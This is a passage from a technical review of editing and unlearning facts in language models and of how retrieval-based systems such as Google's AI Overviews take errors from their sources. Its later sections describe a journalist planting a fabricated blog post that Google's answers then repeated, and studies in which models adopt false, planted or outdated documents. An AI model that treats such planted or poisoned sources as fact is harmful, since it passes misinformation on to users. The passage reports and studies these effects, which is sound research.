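| Method | Reliability | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning one layer, with a limit on each weight's change | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
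| MEND | 99.1% | 65.4% | 37.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

ROME was the only method to do well on all three. For example, after ROME changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model credited Curie with inventing the first vaccine. It still described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as working in astronomy, the same mistake the unedited model made. With MEND and one other method, the same edit made the model describe Millikan as a medical scientist.

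The scores compare only two answers, so an edit can count as a success even if the model would write something else. They also don't show how strongly the model prefers the new answer. After a ROME edit, the new answer's probability was on average 97.9 percentage points above the true answer's on the original prompt, but only 62.7 points above it on reworded prompts. Fifteen volunteers found that ROME's text matched the new fact better than text from the limited form of fine-tuning, but was somewhat less fluent. ROME edits a fact in one direction only, so "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits. Later tests of edited facts have been harder than CounterFact.

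### MEMIT: thousands of facts over several layers

ROME changes one fact at a time. When Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, applied it repeatedly to GPT-J, its performance was already declining by 32 edits. They therefore introduced MEMIT, which calculates one change for many facts:

$$\Delta = R K_1^\top \left(C_0 + K_1 K_1^\top\right)^{-1}$$

$K_1$ contains the keys of all the new facts, one per column, and $R$ contains the differences between their new and current values. $C_0$ is the covariance of existing keys, multiplied by a constant that sets how strongly MEMIT protects them.

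*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) shows that ROME and MEMIT balance the same two aims, storing new facts and preserving old ones. ROME requires the edited key to retrieve exactly the new value. MEMIT allows small errors in the new facts if this reduces the total error. In the two-dimensional example, with $C_0$ set to the identity, MEMIT would move the Eiffel Tower only halfway to Rome and would shift the Louvre by 0.3 of the full edit.

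MEMIT also spreads the edit across several layers, in GPT-J layers 3 to 8, which causal tracing had pointed to. It first finds the hidden state at layer 8 that would produce the new answer. It then edits layer 3 to supply about a sixth of the change needed to reach that state, runs the model again, edits layer 4 to supply a fifth of what remains, and continues this way until layer 8 supplies the rest.

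After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, MEMIT scored 98.9% for reliability, 88.6% for generalisation and 73.7% for locality, which was 83.5% before editing. ROME, also applied 10,000 times, scored about 50% on all three, no better than choosing between the two answers at random. With only a few edits, however, ROME generalised better than MEMIT, probably because it stores each new value exactly.

### AlphaEdit: protecting selected keys

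Even with MEMIT, damage accumulates when a developer edits a model again and again. AlphaEdit, which Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, added to methods of this kind, tries to prevent this by restricting the directions in which $W$ can change. The researchers collect the keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia in a matrix $K_0$. They then calculate a projection matrix $P$, which removes from any change the part that would affect those keys:

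$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

The values of the preserved facts therefore stay the same. If $K_p$ contains the keys of earlier edits, $I$ is the identity matrix and $M = K_1K_1^\top + K_pK_p^\top$, the full change is

$$\Delta_{\text{AlphaEdit}} = R K_1^\top P\,(MP + I)^{-1}$$

In the example with two numbers, protecting the Louvre's key leaves only one direction free, $(0.8, -0.6)$. To still change the Eiffel Tower's location fully to Rome, the row $(1, 0)$ in the edit must become $(1, -0.75)$. The Louvre's output then stays the same. But the output for a subject with the key $(0, 1)$, which ROME left unchanged, now shifts by $-0.75$ times the change made for the Eiffel Tower. Protecting that key too would make any edit impossible, because no direction would be left free.

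A real layer has many more directions, but they can still run out. Few are completely unused, so Fang and colleagues treat a direction as free if the preserved keys have almost no component along it. The protection is therefore approximate and covers only facts whose keys resemble those in the Wikipedia sample.

Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 in batches of 100. AlphaEdit scored 98.9% for reliability and 94.2% for generalisation, while MEMIT scored about 65% on both. AlphaEdit also scored higher for locality, at 67.9% to MEMIT's 51.6%, but the unedited model had scored 89.5%. AlphaEdit's edits therefore changed many facts about similar subjects despite the projection.

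*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) obtained nearly the same three scores on the original models, and similar success on Qwen2.5-3B. However, the edited models often produced incoherent text, and Suresh and Hariharan could not tell whether the edits or a fault in the published code had caused this. On Gemma-2 2B, reliability was only 45%. That model rescales the output of each MLP block, which may distort the value that AlphaEdit inserts. AlphaEdit also failed on Phi-3, but in that test the model barely distinguished true answers from false ones even before editing, so the failure is weak evidence against the method.

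The researchers also continued past the original study's 3,000 edits. After 5,000 edits, reliability had fallen to about 50% in all four models they tested. In GPT-J, it was back at 98% after 10,000. Adding edits should not repair a damaged model, so an error in the evaluation may account for part of the drop. Suresh and Hariharan do not resolve this question. Llama 3's score on general knowledge questions fell more gradually, from about 0.6 to about 0.1 after 10,000 edits.

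### Does tracing predict where an edit will work?

ROME and MEMIT both use causal tracing to choose which layers to edit. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this choice is justified for individual facts, using 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J already completed correctly. Many of these facts traced most strongly to layers such as 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that ROME and MEMIT usually edit.

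For each fact, the researchers measured the tracing effect at a series of layers and then used ROME to edit the fact at each one. They scored an edit by how much it raised the probability of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible rise. If tracing is a good guide to where to edit, edits should work better at layers with larger tracing effects.

They did not. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was $-0.13$, and at most other layers it was near zero. Hase and colleagues then measured how much of the variation in success each factor could explain:

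| Information used to predict success | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect only | 1.6% |
| Edited layer only | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Knowing where a fact traced to therefore added almost nothing once the researchers knew which layer they had edited.

Hase and colleagues found the same pattern when they measured generalisation and locality, used GPT-2 XL or another dataset, or located facts by setting activations to zero. These checks address a possible objection to the original result, that ROME left little for tracing to explain. Its average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so most of the variation probably came from that layer.

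They also tried four other kinds of edit: erasing a fact, strengthening it, restoring the answer that the model gave under noise, and training the model to give the correct answer despite the noise. They made these edits with ROME, MEMIT and two forms of fine-tuning. Across these tests and the original task, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left much more unexplained, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the researchers fine-tuned the model to answer correctly despite the noise, the task most similar to tracing.

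These results don't contradict everything in Meng and colleagues' study, which compared averages over many facts and found that edits generalised best in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject. Hase and colleagues accept that tracing helped to identify this token and the role of MLP blocks. But tracing doesn't identify the best layer to edit for a particular fact. This is less surprising if any middle block can hold any fact, as Meng and colleagues had conjectured. Hase and colleagues suggest much the same: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

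### How an edit can work in the wrong place

Each layer adds its output to a running total, so an edit can outweigh the original fact without removing it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a more specific way this can happen. An MLP block's activations can differ between two prompts along a direction that has no effect on the output, because $W$ maps it to zero. The activations can also have a dormant direction, which would change the answer if altered but normally has the same value for both prompts.

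Suppose the activations for "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in" differ by 10 along the ignored direction and by 0 along the dormant one. If a researcher copies the Colosseum prompt's activation into the Eiffel Tower prompt along the diagonal between these directions, the activation changes by 5 along each. The change along the dormant direction can push the answer towards Rome. The experiment then seems to show where the model stores the tower's location, even though neither direction supplied it before the change.

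Makelov and colleagues found such directions for factual prompts. Copying activations along them often changed the answer, but the effect disappeared when they removed the ignored part or copied the block's entire activation. They also showed that ROME edits in a wide range of GPT-2 XL's middle layers are approximately equivalent to changes along a single direction. ROME can therefore create a new route from the subject to the answer in a layer that wasn't involved in recalling the original fact. This explains how edits can succeed regardless of the tracing results, though it doesn't show how often they work this way.

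The same problem affects behaviours other than factual recall. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a fine-tuned version of Llama. They used probes to choose 16 of its 1,024 attention heads, then added a fixed direction to those heads' outputs. This made the answers more truthful, while the same edit to randomly chosen heads often had no noticeable effect. By the usual standard, this result would count as evidence that the probes had found the right heads.

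But the fixed direction was a poor edit. When Wang and Veitch instead trained the best edit they could for each set of heads, random sets often worked as well as the chosen one, and about as well as training all the layers' attention outputs. Of 24 single heads they picked at random, 5 were as effective, and none of these had scored highly on the probes. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the fault was in the edited component. Comparing that component with random ones is a better test, but only if each gets the best possible edit.

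### Choosing where to edit

Editing methods still use causal tracing. *Moir* (2026) traces each model and edits the six adjacent layers with the largest combined effect. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the technique to edit general rules. It found that a rule's formula and description trace to earlier layers than specific examples of the rule do, so it edits different groups of layers for each.

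Differences of this kind can also come from wording alone. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16 with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", to layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and to layer 20 with a third wording. A developer who relied on tracing would edit a different layer depending on how they phrased the prompt.

How well tracing predicts the best layers to edit also varies between models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that fill in hidden tokens instead of writing from left to right. In LLaDA, the strength of a layer's tracing effect had a correlation of 0.98 with how well edits to that layer worked. In Dream, the correlation was 0.33, because edits continued to work in later layers where the tracing effect had declined. Two other ways of locating facts agreed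 with tracing in both models, so a faulty measurement is unlikely to explain the difference. Unlike Hase and colleagues' main result, these correlations compare layers, so they don't show that tracing can find the best layer for an individual fact.

Even when tracing helps, the benefit can be small. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared ways of choosing which layers to edit in Gemma 3, which accepts images as well as text. Reliability was 94.8% when the researchers edited the last three layers by default and 95.2% when they chose layers by causal tracing. Locality and ordinary generalisation also differed by less than half a point. On a more detailed test of generalisation, tracing raised the score from 70.9% to 75.0%, and choosing layers separately for each input raised it to 76.3%.

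A developer can therefore use tracing to narrow the search, for instance to MLP blocks and the last token of the subject, but should choose the layer by making trial edits and measuring the results. The study of LLaDA and Dream did this at different tokens and groups of layers. Trial edits take more computation than tracing alone, but they directly measure how well an edit works at each location. They still don't show whether an edit replaced the original fact or only outweighed it. If it only outweighed it, the old answer may return when a question leads the model to retrieve the fact in a different way.

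## Edited and deleted facts under realistic tests

An edit to a model's weights is useful only if the corrected fact appears in the answers people get. ROME and MEMIT, which rewrite facts by changing weight matrices, did well on CounterFact, but that benchmark only compares the probabilities of two answers. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) let edited models write their own answers and found that editing corrected far fewer mistakes than earlier results had suggested.

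### QAEdit and the help that earlier tests gave

Yang and colleagues built QAEdit, a benchmark of 19,249 questions from three public question-answering datasets. One question asks who Grete Stern's husband was (Horacio Coppola). For each model, they kept only the questions it had answered wrongly, edited the correct answer into the model and asked again. Each edit started from an unedited copy of the model.

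Earlier studies often scored answers one token at a time. If the correct answer to question $x$ consists of the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\arg\max_v\, p(v \mid x, y_{<t}) = y_t\right]$$

Each term is 1 if the model's most probable token is correct and 0 otherwise. The test uses teacher forcing, meaning the model predicts each token after reading $y_{<t}$, the correct answer up to that point, instead of its own earlier tokens.

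Suppose the answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", with one token per name, and the edited model's first choice is "Albert". The test marks that token wrong, then supplies "Wilhelm" before the model predicts the next token. If the model gets the other two right, it scores 67%, although on its own it might have written "Albert Einstein". Scoring also stops after $n$ tokens, so any mistake the model would have made after that doesn't lower its score.

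In Yang and colleagues' realistic test, an instruction comes before the question, the model writes until it stops on its own, and an LLM judge decides whether the answer is correct. The table shows results for a Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion weights. FT-M is a form of fine-tuning, while GRACE and WISE store edits in added memory and leave the original weights unchanged. The last two columns come from a separate test of 1,000 edits made one after another to the same model.

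| Method | One edit, usual test | One edit, realistic test | 1,000 edits, realistic test | Unrelated answers kept after 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100.0% | 61.1% | 53.1% | 7.2% |
| MEND | 94.2% | 33.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ROME (corrected version) | 95.5% | 58.5% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| MEMIT | 92.9% | 55.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GRACE | 98.3% | 1.2% | 1.5% | 100.0% |
| WISE | 99.8% | 21.6% | 19.5% | 18.4% |

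Single edits averaged 38.5% in the realistic test. Harder questions explain only a small part of the drop, because scores also fell on older benchmarks. Across all methods and three models, the average fell from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact and from 95.6% to 43.8% on ZsRE, another set of factual questions.

The researchers changed the usual test one step at a time to find what had raised the earlier scores, using Llama 3 and 3,000 of the questions. ROME scored 98.5% on the usual test and 93.0% with an instruction before the question. Its score fell to 85.1% when the model had to continue from its own tokens, and to 78.3% when a judge checked for a correct answer instead of counting matching tokens. It fell to 55.6% when the model also had to end the answer itself.

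The last step often found mistakes after a correct answer. Asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, an edited model gave Röntgen's full name and then kept repeating it. In another answer, an edited model correctly gave April 1st as the date of April Fools' Day, then claimed that the day ends at noon on April 2nd. ROME therefore taught the model the new fact more often than the final score of 55.6% implies, but a user would get a good answer far less often than 98.5% of the time.

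### Why edits fail when they accumulate

Developers usually find mistakes over time, so they need to edit the same model repeatedly. After 1,000 consecutive edits, the three models edited with FT-M still gave the new answer 40.5% of the time on average, but kept only about 9% of their unrelated answers. The other methods averaged about 3% on the new facts. GRACE preserved every unrelated answer, mainly because its edits rarely affected what the model wrote.

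Yang and colleagues tracked the decline by using MEMIT to add 100 facts to Llama 3 in five batches. The first batch worked well initially, but adding the others sharply reduced its success rate. Later batches were also less successful from the start.

MEMIT did best when it received all the facts at once, which is how its designers meant it to work, while FT-M did best with one fact at a time. But neither method scored above 30% on 1,000 edits to Llama 3, whatever the batch size.

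### The same answer to a negated question

An edited model can produce the new answer without having learned what it means. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, give the example of Danielle Darrieux, whose native language is French. After an edit changing it to English, a model should complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English". If the sentence ends in "is not", it should name any other language, but edited models often answered "English" in both cases.

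Liu and colleagues made 2,000 edits in batches of 100 with each of nine methods. The table shows how often two of the methods made Llama 3 give exactly the new answer.

| Dataset | MEMIT, "is" | MEMIT, "is not" | AlphaEdit, "is" | AlphaEdit, "is not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 98.2% | 69.4% | 95.6% | 73.1% |
| ZsRE | 95.5% | 87.0% | 94.2% | 87.5% |
| MQuAKE | 96.7% | 60.0% | 91.4% | 53.4% |
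| Wiki-Counterfact | 77.5% | 6.2% | 65.4% | 4.2% |

This probably happens because these methods change what the model retrieves at the last token of the subject, here "Darrieux". The model reads from left to right and has not yet reached "is" or "is not", so the edit has the same effect in both sentences. Only later processing can take account of "not", and the edit does not teach the model to do this. Liu and colleagues also tried the reverse, editing with sentences of the form "is not English" and testing with "is". With MEMIT, Llama 3 still gave the answer the edit was meant to rule out 81.5% of the time on CounterFact.

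The researchers' conclusion that all nine methods collapse on all four datasets is too strong. On Wiki-Counterfact, Llama 3 gave the new answer to only 4% to 8% of the negated questions, although the edits also worked less often on ordinary questions there. Unedited models may handle negation badly too. The main results don't show how often they complete "is not" with their original answer, so editing may not cause every error.

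In a second test, Liu and colleagues asked the model whether each edited statement was true or false. After MEMIT edits, Qwen2.5-7B completed 93.4% of the CounterFact sentences with the new answer, but judged only 37.3% of the same statements true. On MQuAKE, the figures were 69.9% and 14.9%. Guessing would give 50%, so the model seems to have rejected many facts it had just learned to repeat. This fits the idea that an edit can outweigh the original fact without replacing it.

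But the correct response was always "true", so a damaged model that called everything true would get a perfect score. This may explain an exception on MQuAKE, where a method called EMMET scored 74.1% on the true-or-false questions but only 38.2% on completing the sentences.

### Answers that depend on the edited fact

The MQuAKE benchmark tests whether editing a fact also changes the answers that depend on it. For example, if an edit changes the British prime minister from Rishi Sunak to Keir Starmer, the model should also give a new answer when asked for the prime minister's spouse. RippleEdits tests this and other inferences, as well as whether the model keeps the knowledge that the edit should not affect.

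*Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (Pohl, Ploner and Akbik, 2025) compared several editing methods on 2,048 examples from each benchmark. The table shows results for GPT-J with 16 edits at a time. The model wrote a short answer, which counted as correct if it contained the expected text.

| Method | CounterFact | MQuAKE | RippleEdits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 20.0% | 5.0% | 54.3% |
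| MEMIT | 46.2% | 15.3% | 47.5% |
| Adapter trained on the new facts | 44.2% | 13.3% | 53.7% |
| All 16 new facts in the prompt | 51.1% | 19.8% | 47.8% |
| The four most relevant facts in the prompt | 50.5% | 21.3% | 50.0% |

On MQuAKE, every method did better than no edit, but none got a quarter of the answers right. Putting the new fact in the prompt helped only slightly more than editing it into the weights, so the low scores are partly due to GPT-J, a model from 2021, being poor at combining facts, and not just to flaws in editing.

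The unedited model did best on RippleEdits, partly because some of the benchmark's questions test whether old knowledge survives. The scoring may also have contributed, because searching an answer for the expected text can give credit for an accidental match. One answer about where the politician Alcide De Gasperi worked earned credit for "Rome", which the model had mentioned only as his birthplace. When Pohl and colleagues scored answers token by token instead, the unedited model came last, with 35.3% against 50.2% for MEMIT.

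The scoring method also changed the ranking on CounterFact. MEMIT ranked first, with 86.6%, when the test compared the probabilities of two answers, but it ranked below both prompt methods when the model generated its own answer.

### Editing methods for long sequences

Newer methods have largely prevented the collapse after many edits, at least by the field's usual scoring. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, studied why some editors still work after thousands of changes. The successful ones adjust each edit using statistics from all the earlier ones. If $v$ is the gradient for the output of the edited layer, the adjusted version is

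$$\tilde v = \hat\Sigma^{-1/2}(v - \hat\mu)$$

where $\hat\mu$ is the running average of such gradients and $\hat\Sigma$ is their covariance. Subtracting the average removes whatever the edits have in common. Suppose that each edit changes the weights by 1 unit in a direction of its own, and by 0.1 units in a direction that all the edits share. After 10,000 edits, the shared changes would add up to 1,000 units and could damage the whole model. Without the shared part, each edit mostly affects its own fact. Dividing by the covariance then keeps a few highly variable directions from dominating.

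These statistics improve as edits accumulate, so early edits can make later ones more successful. Ma and colleagues therefore refined an earlier method, UltraEdit, into StableEdit, which begins with some practice edits to collect statistics. The table shows how often Llama 3 gave the new answers.

| Method | ZsRE, 20,000 edits | UltraEditBench, 20,000 edits | WikiBigEdit, 500,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
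| No edit | 36.8% | 27.3% | 24.9% |
| MEMIT | 0.1% | 0.7% | – |
| AlphaEdit | 86.1% | 4.5% | – |
| UltraEdit | 90.1% | 85.7% | 69.0% |
| StableEdit | 90.6% | 88.9% | 72.4% |

Llama 3 also kept its general language skills through 30,000 StableEdit edits, while MEMIT and AlphaEdit caused them to decline rapidly.

These scores are probably not comparable with QAEdit's realistic ones. Unedited GPT-J scored 27% on ZsRE in Ma and colleagues' study. Pohl and colleagues measured 28% for the same model with token-by-token scoring, but 7% when it wrote its own answers. Token-by-token scoring may therefore have inflated the new methods' scores, as it did the old ones'. But MEMIT scored close to zero under the same conditions, so the new methods did improve stability.

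The new methods improve a model's recall of edited facts much more than its ability to reason from them. After about 17,000 StableEdit edits, Mistral-7B gave the new answer to 78.9% of direct questions but only 37.2% of questions that required several steps. Without the adjustment, the edits had practically no effect, and the model still answered 29.9% of the multi-step questions. StableEdit therefore raised direct recall by about 40 percentage points but multi-step reasoning by about 7.

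In *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* (2026), the RLSEdit method also stayed stable through 10,000 edits to Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 by limiting how far the weights move from their original values. The tests covered only models with 7 to 8 billion weights. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) reports that general language skills survived 10,000 edits with methods that make successive edits equivalent to one large batch. This fits Yang and colleagues' finding that MEMIT works best when it receives all the facts together. Methods that only penalised changes to earlier edits lasted longer than the original methods, but could still deteriorate after thousands of edits.

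### Can deleted facts come back?

The true-or-false results suggest that an old fact can survive an edit. Liu and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Xie and colleagues, who found that certain prompts made edited models return to their original answers. Researchers have examined whether information survives more closely for machine unlearning, which is meant to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data. Unlearning doesn't supply a replacement fact as editing does, but it can fail in the same way, by hiding information that remains in the weights.

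Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, trained a Llama model with 3 billion weights on biographies of 200 fictitious authors, then used four methods to make it forget two of the authors. Three of the methods scored above 0.91 on a standard measure of forgetting, where 1 is the best score. But when the researchers reworded the questions to get around the unlearning, an LLM judge found the forgotten information in 72.8% to 84.3% of responses, depending on the method, compared with 87.5% for the model without any unlearning.

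The exact rates are uncertain. The test used only 40 questions and one small model, and the judge agreed with a human reviewer on 7 of 10 responses. In two of the three disagreements, the judge had counted an invented answer as a recovered fact.

The model could also have guessed some of its correct answers, such as that an author named Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City. The researchers didn't test the reworded questions on a model that had never read the two biographies, so they could not measure how often guessing would succeed. But guessing is unlikely to explain other answers, such as the name of the French literary prize the same author had won. The study is good evidence that the model retained some of the facts it was meant to forget, but weaker evidence of how many.

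*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) found that researchers could recover unlearned information by changing a model's activations, which suggests that unlearning had suppressed the knowledge instead of removing it. According to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), Anthropic found that 14 of 23 unlearned models still gave the correct answer the highest probability on most questions they had previously answered correctly.

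Unlearned facts can also return by accident. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), fine-tuning on harmless text brought them back, especially when its sentences were structured like those the model had been trained to forget. A developer who removes facts from a model and later fine-tunes it for another purpose therefore needs to test for those facts again.

### When editing is still useful

If an old fact survives somewhere in the weights after an edit, it matters less when the fact is a wrong date or name than when it is private or dangerous information. Editing has advantages for correcting such mistakes. Yang and colleagues tested each model only on questions that it had answered wrongly before editing, so each success is an improvement. When edits were made one at a time, ROME corrected 69.1% of Llama 3's mistakes in the realistic test, and unrelated answers generally changed little.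 On CounterFact, where the new answers are short and simple, the figure was 87.7%.

Editing is also fast. StableEdit takes about a tenth of a second per fact on Llama 3, and AlphaEdit takes about six seconds. Retraining the whole model would cost far too much for a correction this small, so the practical alternatives to editing are to train an adapter or give the model the correct fact when it answers.

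Pohl and colleagues found no large advantage for any of these methods. With 16 new facts, MEMIT scored slightly higher than an adapter on CounterFact and MQuAKE but lower on RippleEdits. Putting the facts in the prompt did somewhat better than MEMIT on all three. Yang and colleagues did not test prompt-based corrections but acknowledge that these might do better on their questions.

Ma and colleagues argue that weight editing has an advantage when there are many corrections. An edited model stays the same size, while a collection of facts outside the model keeps growing, and searching it or reading longer prompts slows down every answer. This is a good reason to edit a model that has to answer without looking anything up. If the model can look up facts, a developer can correct the source instead, without risking damage to the model's other knowledge.

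## Google's AI Overviews: correcting the sources a model reads

A system that looks things up before answering can make a mistake because of a page it has just read, even if the model's training had nothing to do with it. This happened in May 2024, soon after Google launched AI Overviews for all US users. AI Overviews are summaries that a language model writes at the top of Google's search results. One recommended mixing about an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue into pizza sauce to stop the cheese sliding off.

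### The Reddit comment behind the glue advice

The news site 404 Media traced the advice to a Reddit comment posted 11 years earlier, according to Pixel Envy's *Google's A.I. Answers Said to Put Glue in Pizza*. The website 80 Level quotes the comment, which had eight upvotes, recommended the same amount of glue, and said any kind would work "as long as it's non-toxic". These shared details make the comment a very likely source.

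Google's blog post about the errors, *AI Overviews*, supports the diagnosis. Google built the summaries to include only information that top search results back up, and it listed the glue advice among errors that came from sarcastic or "troll-y" forum posts. It blamed other errors on a shortage of good pages. For example, almost nobody had ever asked Google how many rocks to eat, and one of the few pages on the subject was a satirical article that a geological software company had republished.

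Google made more than a dozen changes. It limited the use of satire and of user-written content that could mislead people, and improved its detection of nonsensical questions that should not get an overview. According to 9to5Google, Google also stopped showing overviews for the searches that had produced the glue advice. Changing which pages the model reads can remove the cause of an error, but withholding the overview only hides the error.

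### How retrieval-augmented generation works

AI Overviews are a form of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers with the help of documents that a search has found. A typical system works in four steps:

1. Index. Before anyone asks a question, the system divides its documents into passages and stores each in a searchable form, often as a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
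2. Search. The system converts the question into the same form and finds the passages that match it best.
3. Insert. It copies those passages into the prompt, next to the question.
4. Answer. The model reads the whole prompt and writes a response.

If $x$ is the question, $D$ is the collection of documents and $R(x, D)$ is the set of passages that the search returns, the model gives answer $y$ with probability

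$$p_\theta\big(y \mid x, R(x, D)\big)$$

Training data affect the answer through the weights $\theta$, but a document in $D$ affects it only through the prompt. To measure the effect of document $d$, a developer can remove it and ask again:

$$\text{effect}(d) = p_\theta\big(y \mid x, R(x, D)\big) - p_\theta\big(y \mid x, R(x, D \setminus \{d\})\big)$$

Removing a suspect document and asking the question again is the same counterfactual test as retraining without a suspect example, but it takes seconds. Asking the question with no documents then shows whether the model would make the mistake anyway.

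If removing a page barely changes the answer, that page may still have contributed to the error, because the search will replace it with the next best match, which may contain the same error. The developer also needs to ask the same question several times, since Google's system can give right and wrong answers to it seconds apart.

Outsiders can test how a source affects Google's answers by adding a page to its index, although they cannot remove one. *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a 2026 New York Times article published in the Miami Herald, describes such a test by Thomas Germain, a BBC podcast host. Germain published a blog post that invented a hot-dog-eating championship for technology journalists and ranked Germain first. A day later, Google's answer also ranked Germain first and cited the championship. Because the championship did not exist before the post, this is much stronger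 evidence of causation than the resemblance between the glue advice and the Reddit comment.

### When reports of the error became its source

In June 2024, the developer Colin McMillen searched for "how much glue to add to pizza" and got an overview that again recommended glue. The overview now cited news articles about the original mistake, according to Android Authority's *Google's AI eats its own words, recommends adding glue to pizza again* (2024). Roytburg's *The ‘Google bombing’ 2000s trend is back* (2024) reports that one of these articles was from Business Insider.

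Neither Android Authority nor Fortune, where Roytburg worked, could reproduce the overview, so Google may already have blocked it. But Android Authority got a featured snippet, an older search feature that highlights text from a web page without using generative AI. The snippet took its amount, "an eighth of a cup", from a recent news article. Search could therefore produce the bad advice without a language model misreading the page.

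By then, deleting the Reddit comment would not have been enough. Deleting every page that mentioned the advice would also have removed the articles that mocked it. A keyword filter for "vegetative electron microscopy" has the same problem. It would be better to find pages that explain the mistake and make sure the model treats them as corrections.

### How accurate are AI Overviews now?

At the request of The New York Times, the AI startup Oumi tested AI Overviews with 4,326 searches from SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. The answers were correct 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google replaced Gemini 2 with Gemini 3.

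However, the cited pages became less useful for checking the answers. Among the correct overviews, the share with at least one claim that the cited pages did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%. In the 2026 test, only 39% of all overviews were both correct and fully supported.

Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and does not reflect what people search for. Oumi has a commercial interest, since it sells tools for building models like the one that checked the citations. It used language models as judges and checked only a small sample by hand. It also could not see exactly what Gemini had read, so a claim that the cited text did not support may have come from another page.

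Some errors occurred even though the search had found a correct source, so the fault lay in how the model used it. When asked what year the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google linked to the organisation's list of members, which included Ma, but answered that there was no record of his induction.

### When a document contradicts the model

Correcting a document works only if the model uses the document rather than what it learned in training. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested this with 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, sports records, dates, names and places. Six models answered first without a document, then with one that contained either the right answer or an altered one. The table covers cases where only the model or only the document was right.

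| Model | Followed a wrong document | Followed a right document | Kept its own wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 90.1% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 88.1% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 86.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 90.3% | 4.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 84.1% | 5.7% |
| Llama 3 | 52.9% | 79.3% | 4.1% |

A correct document therefore usually fixed the mistake. In most of the remaining cases, the model gave a third answer instead of repeating its first one. But because the model tended to follow documents, a wrong document often led it to change a correct answer to a wrong one.

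The models followed documents less often when the altered answer was far from their own, and more often when they had less confidence in their own answer. For example, GPT-4o gave the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine as 20 mg, but the correct figure was 30 mg. It answered 30 mg when shown the original document and 45 mg when shown an altered one, but still answered 20 mg when the document gave 300 mg. This tendency protects against absurd errors, but could also block a correction when the model's own answer is very wrong.

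Newer models still tend to follow what they read. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) placed one false sentence before each of 450 questions, mostly about creative works. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. Even for the best-known third of the facts, four of the five models tested followed the false sentence at least 94% of the time.

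The danger is greater when the wrong document is plausible. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) had a language model write documents that supported wrong answers to advanced questions in psychology, economics and health. They used only questions that all five tested models could reliably answer without a document. When given the documents, the models adopted the wrong answer in most cases. Across these questions and two older collections, only about a third of responses mentioned the conflict. For Gemini and two open models, the conflict appeared more often in their reasoning than in their responses to the user.

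Making a model more sceptical of the documents it reads can help, but it also makes correcting those documents less effective. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) describes a method that weighs the document against the model's own knowledge. On ClashEval's altered documents, it raised accuracy by 35.6 percentage points for a Qwen model and 16.4 for a Llama model. But on housing-law questions, which Qwen got wrong 60% of the time on its own, the method, at the setting the researchers had chosen in advance, did worse than simply giving the model the documents.

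### Old versions that stay in the index

A document can also become wrong when the world changes. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 reversals of official guidance in medicine, law, software and platform policy. Four open models followed the current document 97% to 100% of the time. Some of those documents agreed with the answer the model would have given without them, so ClashEval is a better guide to how often a document corrects a mistake.

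When the researchers instead supplied the outdated document and told the models to follow it, between 17% and 91% of previously correct answers became wrong, depending on the model and subject. Without that instruction, 30% of Llama's correct answers and 37% of Qwen's still became wrong. GPT-5.5 also changed 74 of its 83 correct medical answers to wrong ones.
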